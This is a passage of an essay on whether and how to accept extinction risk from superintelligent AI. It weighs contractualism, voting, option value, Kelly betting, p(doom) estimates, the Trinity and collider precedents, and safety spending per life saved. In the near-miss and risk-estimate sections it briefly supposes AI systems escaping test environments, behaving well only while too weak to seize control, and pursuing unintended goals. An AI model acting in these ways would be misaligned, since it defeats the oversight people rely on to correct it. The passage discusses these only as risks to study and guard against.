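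Frick's approach is more favorable to the sick. Suppose a launch has a ten percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise lets a patient with one year left live for forty. The launch raises the patient's expected remaining life from one year to 36, so the patient loses 35 expected years under a ban. A healthy person with sixty years left who gains nothing from AI loses six expected years from a launch. The patient has the stronger objection, and since contractualists don't add objections together, it would prevail even if billions of healthy people objected to the launch.

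This result is hard to accept, and Frick has a way to avoid it. He thinks we should rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the same money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of death from 3 to 1 percent. But if there are 1,000 other miners, he thinks the total loss of life should count too. Rüger objects that this borrows from the utilitarian view that contractualism was supposed to replace. Anyone who makes this exception for 1,000 miners should also make it for eight billion people. The sick still have a serious complaint, which is a good reason to fund other medical research generously and to make any delay no longer than safety requires.

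### Can a vote stand in for consent?

Elected governments set speed limits and license power stations without asking each person exposed to the risks to approve them. People who lose a vote have at least had a say and can try to change the law. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson argues that experts should investigate the facts and leave decisions about risk to this wider political process, partly because it allows for bargaining. For example, voters might agree to some risk from AI only if companies guaranteed everyone access to new treatments. Such bargaining could help make the exchange of risks and benefits fairer.

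Some philosophers instead ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own age, health or wealth. Hansson doubts that this gives a definite answer, because people in that position might still follow different rules for choosing under risk. Someone who maximizes expected years of life might accept a gamble that someone with Buchak's cautious risk function would refuse.

Little evidence suggests that the public has authorised the current pace of AI development. Surveys of Americans generally find that more people are concerned than excited about AI. These surveys don't show what risk of extinction people would accept, and some of the concerned may be thinking about jobs. Still, the finding weakens the claim that people have consented by using AI products. Using a chatbot doesn't imply consent to building a superintelligence, just as using electricity doesn't imply consent to a nuclear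 reactor next door.

A vote can also lack authority over many of the people it affects. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out almost everyone a catastrophe would kill. Children couldn't vote either. And some things would be wrong even if a majority voted for them, such as 60 passengers playing Russian roulette on the other 40.

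A vote has more authority when the people who approve a risk also bear it. Extinction would kill both supporters and opponents of a launch, so their votes would be less suspect than those of the 60 passengers, although older voters would have more to gain and less to lose. The fairest available procedure might be an agreement among governments that represent most of humanity, reached before a launch and after an open debate about the odds. The same procedure could also authorise a ban, which would bind even sick people who would rather take the gamble.

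## Does it matter that extinction is irreversible and its probability cannot be measured?

Governments can't make AI safe the way they made flying safe, by letting accidents happen and fixing their causes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. Engineers put another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered its cabin pressure thousands of times to simulate flights, until metal fatigue split the cabin wall. Manufacturers then built stronger cabins.

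This method works only if people survive to investigate and still have other aircraft to fix, and human extinction would leave nobody to do either. After a permanent loss of control, survivors might work out what had gone wrong but be unable to correct it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) draws the usual lesson from risk management, that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

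People can learn from most of the harm that AI has done so far. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) cites the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,600 reports, including one of a self-driving car that hit a child in California and one of scammers who used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Engineers, banks and courts can respond to such cases, and even after a cyberattack that killed thousands, people could still prevent the next one.

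People can also learn about worse accidents from near misses, as they do in aviation. When an AI system breaks out of a test environment, its developers learn of a weakness while the damage is still small. But this helps against extinction only if the fatal failure resembles the earlier ones. If a system behaved well only because it was too weak to seize control, its record would be reassuring until it became strong enough. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

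### What it is worth to wait

When a mistake would be permanent, it can be better to wait for more information. Arrow and Fisher (1974) explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using an example that Sunstein (2008) retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. The authorities can either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If they don't yet know how much people will value the forest, preserving it for now has an option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until they know more.

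Suppose logged land earns $50 million a decade. The standing forest is worth $30 million in the first decade. In the second it will be worth either nothing or $100 million, with equal odds, and officials will find out which just before that decade begins.

| Decision | First decade | Second decade (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | $50m | $50m | $100m |
| Wait, but learn nothing | $30m | $50m | $80m |
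| Wait, then decide with the new information | $30m | $75m | $105m |

In the last row, officials log the forest if it turns out to be worthless and keep it if it proves to be worth $100 million, so they can expect $75 million. Learning adds $25 million, which is the option value. Waiting costs $20 million in lost income from the first decade, leaving a net gain of $5 million. If the forest were worth only $20 million in the first decade, waiting would cost $30 million and officials should log at once.

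Option value also disappears if the decision is easy to undo. If officials could restore the redwoods overnight at no cost, they should log now, collect $50 million, and choose again in the second decade, for an expected total of $125 million. The OECD, which calls this value "quasi-option value" in its guidance, therefore says it exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

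Launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone is like logging the forest, in that people who postpone it can still do it later. But postponing has option value only if they use the time to learn something.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein warns that precautions can cause permanent losses too. A country that cuts fossil fuel use to avoid irreversible climate change may build nuclear plants that create other irreversible dangers, and it can't recover the money it spends on either measure. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," Sunstein writes. With AI, the permanent losses from delay include the deaths that Bostrom counts in his model.

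Irreversibility therefore doesn't settle the question for either side. It does favor waiting when the other considerations are closely balanced, because the people still alive can end a delay that has gone on too long, but nobody can correct a launch that kills everyone.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the spread of a technology through an economy. In their model, the new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as it becomes more confident.

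The main example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, twice the 10 percent figure from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. If it is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Half the industries using the technology when disaster strikes cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere.

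If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more in the total, so a few years' delay matters less. When the possible damage is small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

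The model supports caution about AI in schools or the media better than it supports a particular schedule for superintelligence. It assumes that a disaster would arrive at the same rate however many industries had adopted the technology, so society can learn about the risk just by waiting. But forty years without a disaster would be little evidence that superintelligence was safe to build if nobody had built one in that time. The model also assumes that people survive a disaster and that half of their industries go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their results, and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

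Their argument about companies depends less on these details. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt a dangerous technology too soon. One remedy they consider is to let low-risk industries use it freely but keep it out of the most dangerous ones until the evidence improves.

### Why a gambler should not bet everything

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that someone could favor taking risks with most technologies and still oppose the race to build advanced AI. He agreed with Aaronson that people had been too cautious about nuclear power. Inventions such as medicines sometimes do harm, but a society that keeps betting on them comes out far ahead. A sensible gambler, however, never stakes everything on one bet, however good the odds, and Alexander thought that building a technology that could destroy the world would be such a bet.

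The rule comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, who asked in 1956 what share of their money gamblers should bet each time if they want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a fair coin triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. A gambler who bets a fraction f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + 2f after heads and by 1 − f after tails. Over many flips, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by

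(1 + 2f)(1 − f) = 1 + f − 2f².

This is highest when f is one quarter. The gambler's wealth then grows by 12.5 percent for every two flips, one heads and one tails, and after 50 of each it is about 360 times what it was at the start. A gambler who bets half each time doubles their money on heads and halves it on tails, so equal numbers of heads and tails leave them with what they started with. One who bets everything on five flips in a row is ruined 31 times in 32, because a single tails loses it all.

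However, the gambler who bets everything each time has the higher average result, at 7.6 times the original stake, compared with 1.8 times for someone who bets a quarter of their money each time. The average is higher because the one winner in 32 ends up with 243 times the stake. A person who valued every dollar equally would maximize expected utility by betting everything. Kelly's rule is right for people who value each doubling of their wealth equally, which is the logarithmic utility in one of Jones's models.

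Taken literally, the rule is too strict for decisions about extinction. It treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so it forbids even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that loss, however large the benefit. Humanity can't obey such a rule, because asteroids already expose it to more risk than that. Jones's models avoid this problem by treating extinction as a finite loss.

One can also fairly object that AI is not a single bet. A chess program and a chatbot are separate projects, and neither stakes the whole of civilization. Such projects fit Kelly's advice to make many limited bets and raise the stakes as wealth grows, but a system that could overpower everyone does not. A developer who wants to launch one could best reply that refusing could also be an all-or-nothing bet, if superintelligence is the only protection against some other fatal danger.

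Alexander is still right on one point, that a ruined gambler also loses the chance to win later bets. Extinction would deprive humanity of the benefits of all future inventions, including a safer AI, so the loss L in the threshold formula should include them. Alexander can therefore consistently support nuclear power and refuse a gamble that might leave humanity with nothing. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but humanity kept nearly everything it had.

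### Counting crashes and guessing at doom

Option value and Kelly's rule both show why an irreversible loss calls for care, but applying either to AI still requires an estimate of how likely the loss is. Analysts can measure the frequency of plane crashes by dividing accidents by flights, whereas p(doom) is a judgment because there are no past human extinctions to count.

Shendruk made this criticism in September 2026, a few days after Hubinger's post. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that people trust it because of the speaker's reputation rather than the method. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that extinction forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. In the 2022 forecasting study that produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, answers in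 nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 percent. Shendruk thinks that averaging such answers only produces another baseless number.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) had already argued, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that the estimates have some basis. Forecasters can break an extinction scenario into steps and look for evidence about each. For example, machines already outperform people at many tasks, some AI systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

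Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to criticize, but doesn't make it precise. Suppose someone estimates an 80 percent chance that superintelligence will be developed, a 30 percent chance that it would then have dangerous goals, and a 40 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. The product is 9.6 percent. A critic who halves each number gets 1.2 percent, and nobody has data that could show which is right.

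Judgments about risk can still be useful. Price recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a long record to count from. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. The engineers' estimate was much closer than the managers' figure, but they understood the shuttle better than AI researchers understand a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

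Shendruk's criticism is therefore a good reason not to treat ten percent as a measurement, including in elaborate calculations, but it doesn't justify putting the risk near zero, which would also be a hunch.

### Is ignorance a reason for caution?

Tokson argues that regulators who can't calculate the odds should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein (2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. With one option, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems sensible to take the second.

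The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense under three conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. AI arguably meets the first two, but it fails the third if a superintelligence could give people centuries of healthy life. Sunstein warns that a regulator who always eliminates the worst case may also eliminate "miracles". Maximin provides no basis for choosing whether to ban AI if the worst outcome of a ban is also extinction, perhaps in a pandemic that AI would have prevented.

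A better argument for caution is that people often don't need a precise probability. Sunstein describes breakeven analysis, in which a regulator asks whether an uncertain quantity could plausibly fall on the other side of the threshold that would change the decision. The holiday traveller who will accept a crash risk of at most 1 in 7,300 doesn't need to know whether the engineers' true figure is 1 percent or 10 percent, because either is far too high. Likewise, someone who would accept at most a 2 percent risk from AI, and who thinks the true risk is between 5 and 50 percent, already knows enough to refuse. If their range were 0.1 to 10 percent, they would have to learn more or decide how to act without knowing whether the risk exceeds their limit.

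Price adds that wrongly dismissing the danger would do more harm than wrongly taking it seriously, so people who want to dismiss it should carry the heavier burden of proof. As a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI, Price suggests aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The units are a problem, because nobody knows how much AI development corresponds to one flight.

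Ignorance alone can't justify caution, however, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Concern about AI rests on a mechanism, which is that a system more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. Critics can dispute this mechanism, but they can't dismiss the concern for lacking one, as they can with the pencil.

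### Three in a million before the Trinity test

Scientists have twice had to ask what chance of destroying the world is low enough to accept. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction that would burn up the atmosphere or the oceans. The novelist Pearl Buck later interviewed Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the bomb project, about the danger. She reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

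The famous number probably didn't come from a calculation. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicists' report gave strong reasons why the reaction could not happen, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton did regard such a risk as roughly the most he could accept.

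With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. That limit is 300 times Russell's one in 100 million a year, though it covered a single wartime project. Hubinger's ten percent is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit. Someone who thinks Compton was reckless can't easily approve of a ten percent risk unless they expect far more from AI than the Allies expected from the bomb.

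### The collider debate

In 1999 people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create "strangelets". In theory, these clumps of exotic matter could turn everything they touched into more strangelets and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists argued that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group concluded that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". The other group at first wrote that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

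Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A limit of two in 100 million gave 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The second group removed its reassuring remarks after Kent criticized them.

Kent then worked out a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the annual risk to the few people living nearest a site below one in a million. For a disaster that would kill everyone, the same number of expected deaths implies a limit of about one in a million billion a year. Counting future generations would make the limit about ten million times stricter.

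| Figure | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit, 1945 | 3 in 1 million | 7,000 |
| Collider, second group's weakest revised bound | 1 in 100,000 over ten years | 60,000 |
| Collider, first group's main bound | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 120 |
| Russell's limit for AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| Kent's standard, present people only | 1 in 1 million billion a year | 0.000006 a year |
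| Hubinger's estimate for AI | 10% over ten years | 800 million |

The collider figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The physicists thought on theoretical grounds that the danger was zero. Kent didn't dispute this, but argued that the bounds alone could not justify going ahead. Kent also conceded that the stricter standard leaves out benefits. Basic physics has at least a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that chance may well be larger than one in a million billion.

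Ord and colleagues found a different weakness in very low estimates. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The total probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance given such a flaw, the true risk is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

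Experts do make such errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a flaw in the safety argument for the Brookhaven collider, which had already run for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival, but observers always find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. The flaw turned out not to matter, because their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

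A flaw in one safety argument can be less dangerous when independent arguments support the same conclusion. Physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe because any black holes it produced would evaporate, any that didn't evaporate would carry an electric charge, and stable, uncharged ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

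Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed raises very low estimates of AI risk and lowers very high ones. If the reasoning behind the superforecasters' 0.38 percent has a 10 percent chance of being badly flawed, and the risk would then be 5 percent, the combined figure is 0.84 percent, more than twice as high. If the reasoning behind Irving's 50 percent has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 5 percent, the combined figure is 36.5 percent. An estimate near ten percent may change little, but anyone who wants to show that AI meets Russell's limit needs arguments at least as strong as those the collider physicists had. No accepted theory of intelligence rules out a catastrophe in the way that established physics ruled out a burning atmosphere.

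Kent thought society should agree on an acceptable level of risk before a dangerous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should help check whether it meets that limit. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team defend a safety argument while another tries to break it. The Brookhaven physicists at least published their reasoning before the collider started, which allowed Kent to find the mistakes. AI developers could also publish their reasoning before they launch a system they think might be able to escape human control.

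## Do governments value lives consistently across disasters?

Governments rarely state what chance of a catastrophe they would accept, but they do decide how much to spend on reducing different dangers. If a government spends far more to prevent a death from one danger than from another, it has to name a relevant difference or admit a mistake. Jones, who estimated how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify, has also compared spending on AI safety with spending to reduce other dangers. He thinks the United States should probably spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety.

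### The official price of a small risk

American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million or more. This is a rate for trading money against small risks, not the price of killing someone. For a one percent risk, the sum is

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person,

which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. Economists estimate the rate from much smaller risks, such as those that workers accept in return for higher pay, so it is less reliable for a risk this large.

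The value that officials place on preventing a death also varies. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and uses $14.2 million for 2025, after adjusting for changes in prices and incomes. British officials used a little over £1 million in 2001, when American estimates averaged about $7 million, according to the philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2006) in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*. Americans had higher incomes, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap. British officials also doubled their figure for deaths from cancer, and the British railway industry used a higher figure for accidents that killed several people at once.

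In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in the air. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its old methods had given the public "false precision and confidence". The EPA will still estimate how much pollution its rules prevent, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), so a *New York Times* headline went too far in saying that the agency now valued human life at "Zero Dollars". But when officials add up costs and benefits in dollars, they can easily overlook a benefit that has no dollar value. The EPA could have avoided this problem by giving a range of dollar values, which would also have shown the uncertainty.

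### What it costs to save a year of life

Actual spending varies far more than official rates. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) compared 587 American measures by net cost per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

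Tammy Tengs gave more examples in *Dying Too Soon*, a 1997 report for the think tank NCPA. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, heart transplants cost $158,000, and controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. About a fifth of black newborns went unscreened. Moving $45,000 from the phosphorus controls to screening would cover those newborns and add 192 years of life, while the plants' workers would lose about three days of life in total.

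With John Graham of Harvard, Tengs then estimated how many more lives the country could save by spending its money better. The 185 measures with national data cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would save 1.23 million years, a gain the researchers equated to about 60,000 more lives a year. Or the country could save the same number of lives as before for $31.1 billion less. That reduction exceeds the original $21.4 billion because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

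Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder". In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) found serious problems with the estimate. The EPA had never put 79 of the 90 environmental measures into effect, yet Tengs and Graham apparently treated at least 59 of those as at least partly in place, which would mean reallocating money that nobody was spending. The list also included the phosphorus controls five times, because several analysts had studied them. Most of the possible gains came from medicine and injury prevention, and moving money within the EPA would have produced less than 2 percent of them.

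Heinzerling also objected that the studies left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature, and that they discounted future years of life by 5 percent a year. Discounting greatly reduces the counted benefit of preventing cancer, which often develops decades after exposure. If a rule prevents a death twenty years from now and the person then lives another twenty years, the benefit counts as less than five years.

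These objections weaken the estimate of 60,000 lives more than they weaken the basic comparison. Discounting shrinks the benefit by a factor of about four in the cancer example, but the phosphorus controls cost about 23,000 times as much per year of life saved as sickle cell screening. It's harder to say what the government should do about the difference. Phosphorus companies pay for their own emission controls, so repealing the rule would raise their profits but wouldn't fund any screening unless the government taxed the savings.

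### British trains and roads

Wolff compares rail and road travel, two dangers that the British government manages. In the decade before he wrote, train accidents killed about six passengers a year, while about 3,500 people a year died on the roads. When researchers asked around 1,000 people how many passengers died in railway accidents each year, the average answer was 99.

Britain had recently spent about £585 million on technology that makes a collision less likely if a train passes a red signal. This worked out to between £5 million and £20 million per life saved, depending on how analysts counted injuries and how many years they considered. A more complete system, Automatic Train Protection, would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million per passenger life saved. Wolff reports signs that spending as much on road safety as on the recent railway improvements might have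 prevented about ten times as many deaths.

Precautions on the railway may even have caused deaths. In October 2000 a broken rail derailed a high-speed train at Hatfield, killing four people. The industry then imposed speed limits across the network while it checked the track, and the delays led many passengers to drive instead. By one estimate, this caused as many as five extra road deaths in the first month. Wolff thinks these passengers were responding sensibly to a railway that practically no longer had a timetable. They were not necessarily afraid, unlike the Americans who avoided flying after September 11.

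Wolff calls the claim that safety spending is irrational if the same money could save more lives elsewhere the "irrationality argument". It resembles the case for a single rate of exchange between money and safety. Wolff objects that the argument assumes safety policy aims only to reduce deaths. If policy also aims to make people feel safe or to respond to wrongdoing, spending that looks wasteful may make sense.

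Fear is itself a harm, and Wolff suggests that an almost useless safety device might sometimes be the cheapest way to relieve it. At £100 million per life, spending £3.6 billion on Automatic Train Protection would save 36 people, whose lives British officials would value at about £36 million in total. The remaining £3.56 billion is roughly £60 for every person in Britain. Some of it might have bought better train services, which by then was most supporters' main argument for the system. To justify the rest as reassurance, they would have to show that people would feel £60 better off and that nothing cheaper would work. Telling people the true number of deaths would cost much less, although Wolff doubts that they would believe the officials.

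Blame depends on what causes a death. A house may burn down because a rat gnawed through a wire, an electrician did careless work or an arsonist set it alight. A society might want to stop the arsonist first, even if rat control would save more lives for the same money. Wolff suspects that governments already spend more on preventing murder than valuing each life at £1 million would justify. This may be because malicious people are unpredictable, so nobody can calculate the risk they pose, or because people find malice outrageous.

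Outrage is a good reason to punish arsonists, but a weaker reason to let more people die in accidental fires, whose victims lose just as much. Wolff argues that analysts should record the cause of a danger, as well as its size and probability, before they call a policy irrational, but he doesn't decide how much weight blame should have.

Spending can also be uneven when nobody is acting irrationally. A railway company can't spend its budget on safer roads, and a fatal crash would ruin its reputation, so it may sensibly spend more on safety than the official rate requires. A finance minister who can move money between rail and roads can't justify uneven spending this way.

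### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the pandemic. COVID-19 killed roughly 0.3 percent of Americans, and the country lost about 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones reasons that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile, even for people who care only about those alive today.

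Let s be the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk of extinction. They are spending the right amount when

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where δ is the probability of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The remaining term, η, describes how well the money works. It is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

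Jones uses a 1 percent risk for δ. Dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 a year gives a V of about 180. For η, Jones thinks it plausible that raising spending by 1 percent would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level. The lower-bound estimate is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent.

To check the result in dollars, suppose each person already spends $1,000. Raising this by 1 percent costs $10 and lowers the 1 percent risk by one in a million. At $10 million a life, that reduction is also worth $10, so $1,000 is the right amount. This is 1.8 percent of a year's consumption, but it covers the whole period before the danger arrives. Spread over a decade, it is $100 a year, or about 0.18 percent of annual consumption.

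Jones's full model gives much larger numbers. In the main example, the danger arrives after ten years and spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. In ten million simulations with other assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent of GDP, although a third of them gave zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

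These yearly figures don't fit the assumptions behind them. Lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. The model seems to include only one year of lost consumption, although people would give it up for ten. Under the assumptions of the main example, even the first dollars spent would each bring only about 40 cents of benefit, so the right amount to spend would be zero.

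But the answer changes with the size of the risk. If the risk is 10 percent, as Hubinger believes, spending a year's GDP would lower it by 2.5 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $250,000 per person and would cost $85,000 per person. The answer also depends on how well the spending works, which Jones had no data to estimate. If some research projects could lower the risk cheaply, they would be worth funding even at a risk of 1 percent.

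### Chevalier's asteroids

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in preventing an AI catastrophe. But she points out that governments have been unwilling to spend on this scale to prevent an asteroid impact, which could also cause extinction.

Chevalier starts from a 1 in 700,000 yearly chance of an asteroid that could end civilization. An asteroid large enough to destroy a city has a 1 in 20,000 chance of striking somewhere on Earth and, if it does, a 2 percent chance of hitting the United States. The danger to Americans is therefore

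1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 = about 2.4 in a million a year.

In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that this and other work on planetary defense have halved the danger, and generously puts the cost at $3 billion. Over ten years, the chance of disaster falls by 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, the sum is

340 million × 12/1,000,000 = about 4,080 expected lives,

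$3 billion ÷ 4,080 = about $735,000 per life.

Chevalier rounds this to $0.75 million. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because someone with forty years left to live will have only thirty when the danger arrives in ten years.

The calculation is rough, as Chevalier says. It treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed every American. Leaving out the smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life. If a larger one would kill only half of all Americans, the figure rises to about $2.5 million, still a third of Jones's. If it would kill all eight billion people on Earth, counting foreigners lowers the figure to only about $50,000.

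A low cost per life saved doesn't prove that a government places a low value on life. A parent who buys a $5 smoke alarm does not value their child at $5, and a government that funds sickle cell screening does not value children less because the screening is cheap. Showing that the United States spends too little on asteroid defense requires showing that more money would buy more safety at a similar price. Chevalier therefore assumes that the technology has constant returns, meaning each additional dollar does as much good as the last. If the first few billion dollars paid for the easiest improvements, the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

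Chevalier offers several explanations for the gap, if it is real. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. That would be surprising, since the British rail industry gives extra weight to accidents with several deaths. People may also misjudge very small probabilities. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA, but few could have said how much that would cost.

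Countries may also hope that others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. However, this explains Europe's spending better than America's. Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million counts only American lives, so even a selfish American government should have spent more, unless it expected other countries to do the work. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse with AI, because if the United States slowed its AI companies, other countries could profit by speeding theirs up.

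### Is AI underfunded, or did the pandemic cost too much?

The table compares the cost of preventing one death in several of these cases.

| Case | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|
| Automatic Train Protection in Britain (proposed) | About £100 million |
| US Department of Transportation, official value for 2025 | $14.2 million |
| Jones, value of a life today | $10 million |
| Earlier British system for trains that pass red signals | £5 million to £20 million |
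| Asteroid defense, according to Chevalier | $0.75 million |
| COVID-19 precautions, if they halved the number of deaths | $0.65 million |

The last figure comes from dividing 4 percent of American GDP in 2020, about $850 billion, by the 1.3 million Americans who died. If precautions prevented as many deaths as occurred, they cost little per life saved. At $10 million a life, they had to prevent only about 85,000 deaths to be worth the lost output. Someone who thinks the response was excessive therefore has to argue that it prevented very few deaths, or that it did great harm that GDP doesn't measure, such as lost schooling and loneliness. Most of the people it saved were old, so its benefit looks smaller when measured in years of life saved.

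The pandemic is weak evidence of what governments will pay. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, whom Jones cites, found that customer traffic at American businesses fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. People mostly stayed home by choice, to protect themselves and their families. Jones also concedes that nobody has shown that the 4 percent was the right amount.

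The pandemic comparison also justifies less spending on AI risk than Jones's model does. If 4 percent of GDP was a reasonable price for dealing with a 0.3 percent risk, a 1 percent risk would justify about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. That assumes precautions would work as well against AI as against a virus, which people could avoid by staying at home.

Wolff would also consider it important that nobody makes asteroids, whereas AI companies create the danger they warn about and hope to profit from it. This may give governments a reason to do more about AI than about an equally likely asteroid strike. But blame is mainly a reason to make the companies pay, and Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research.

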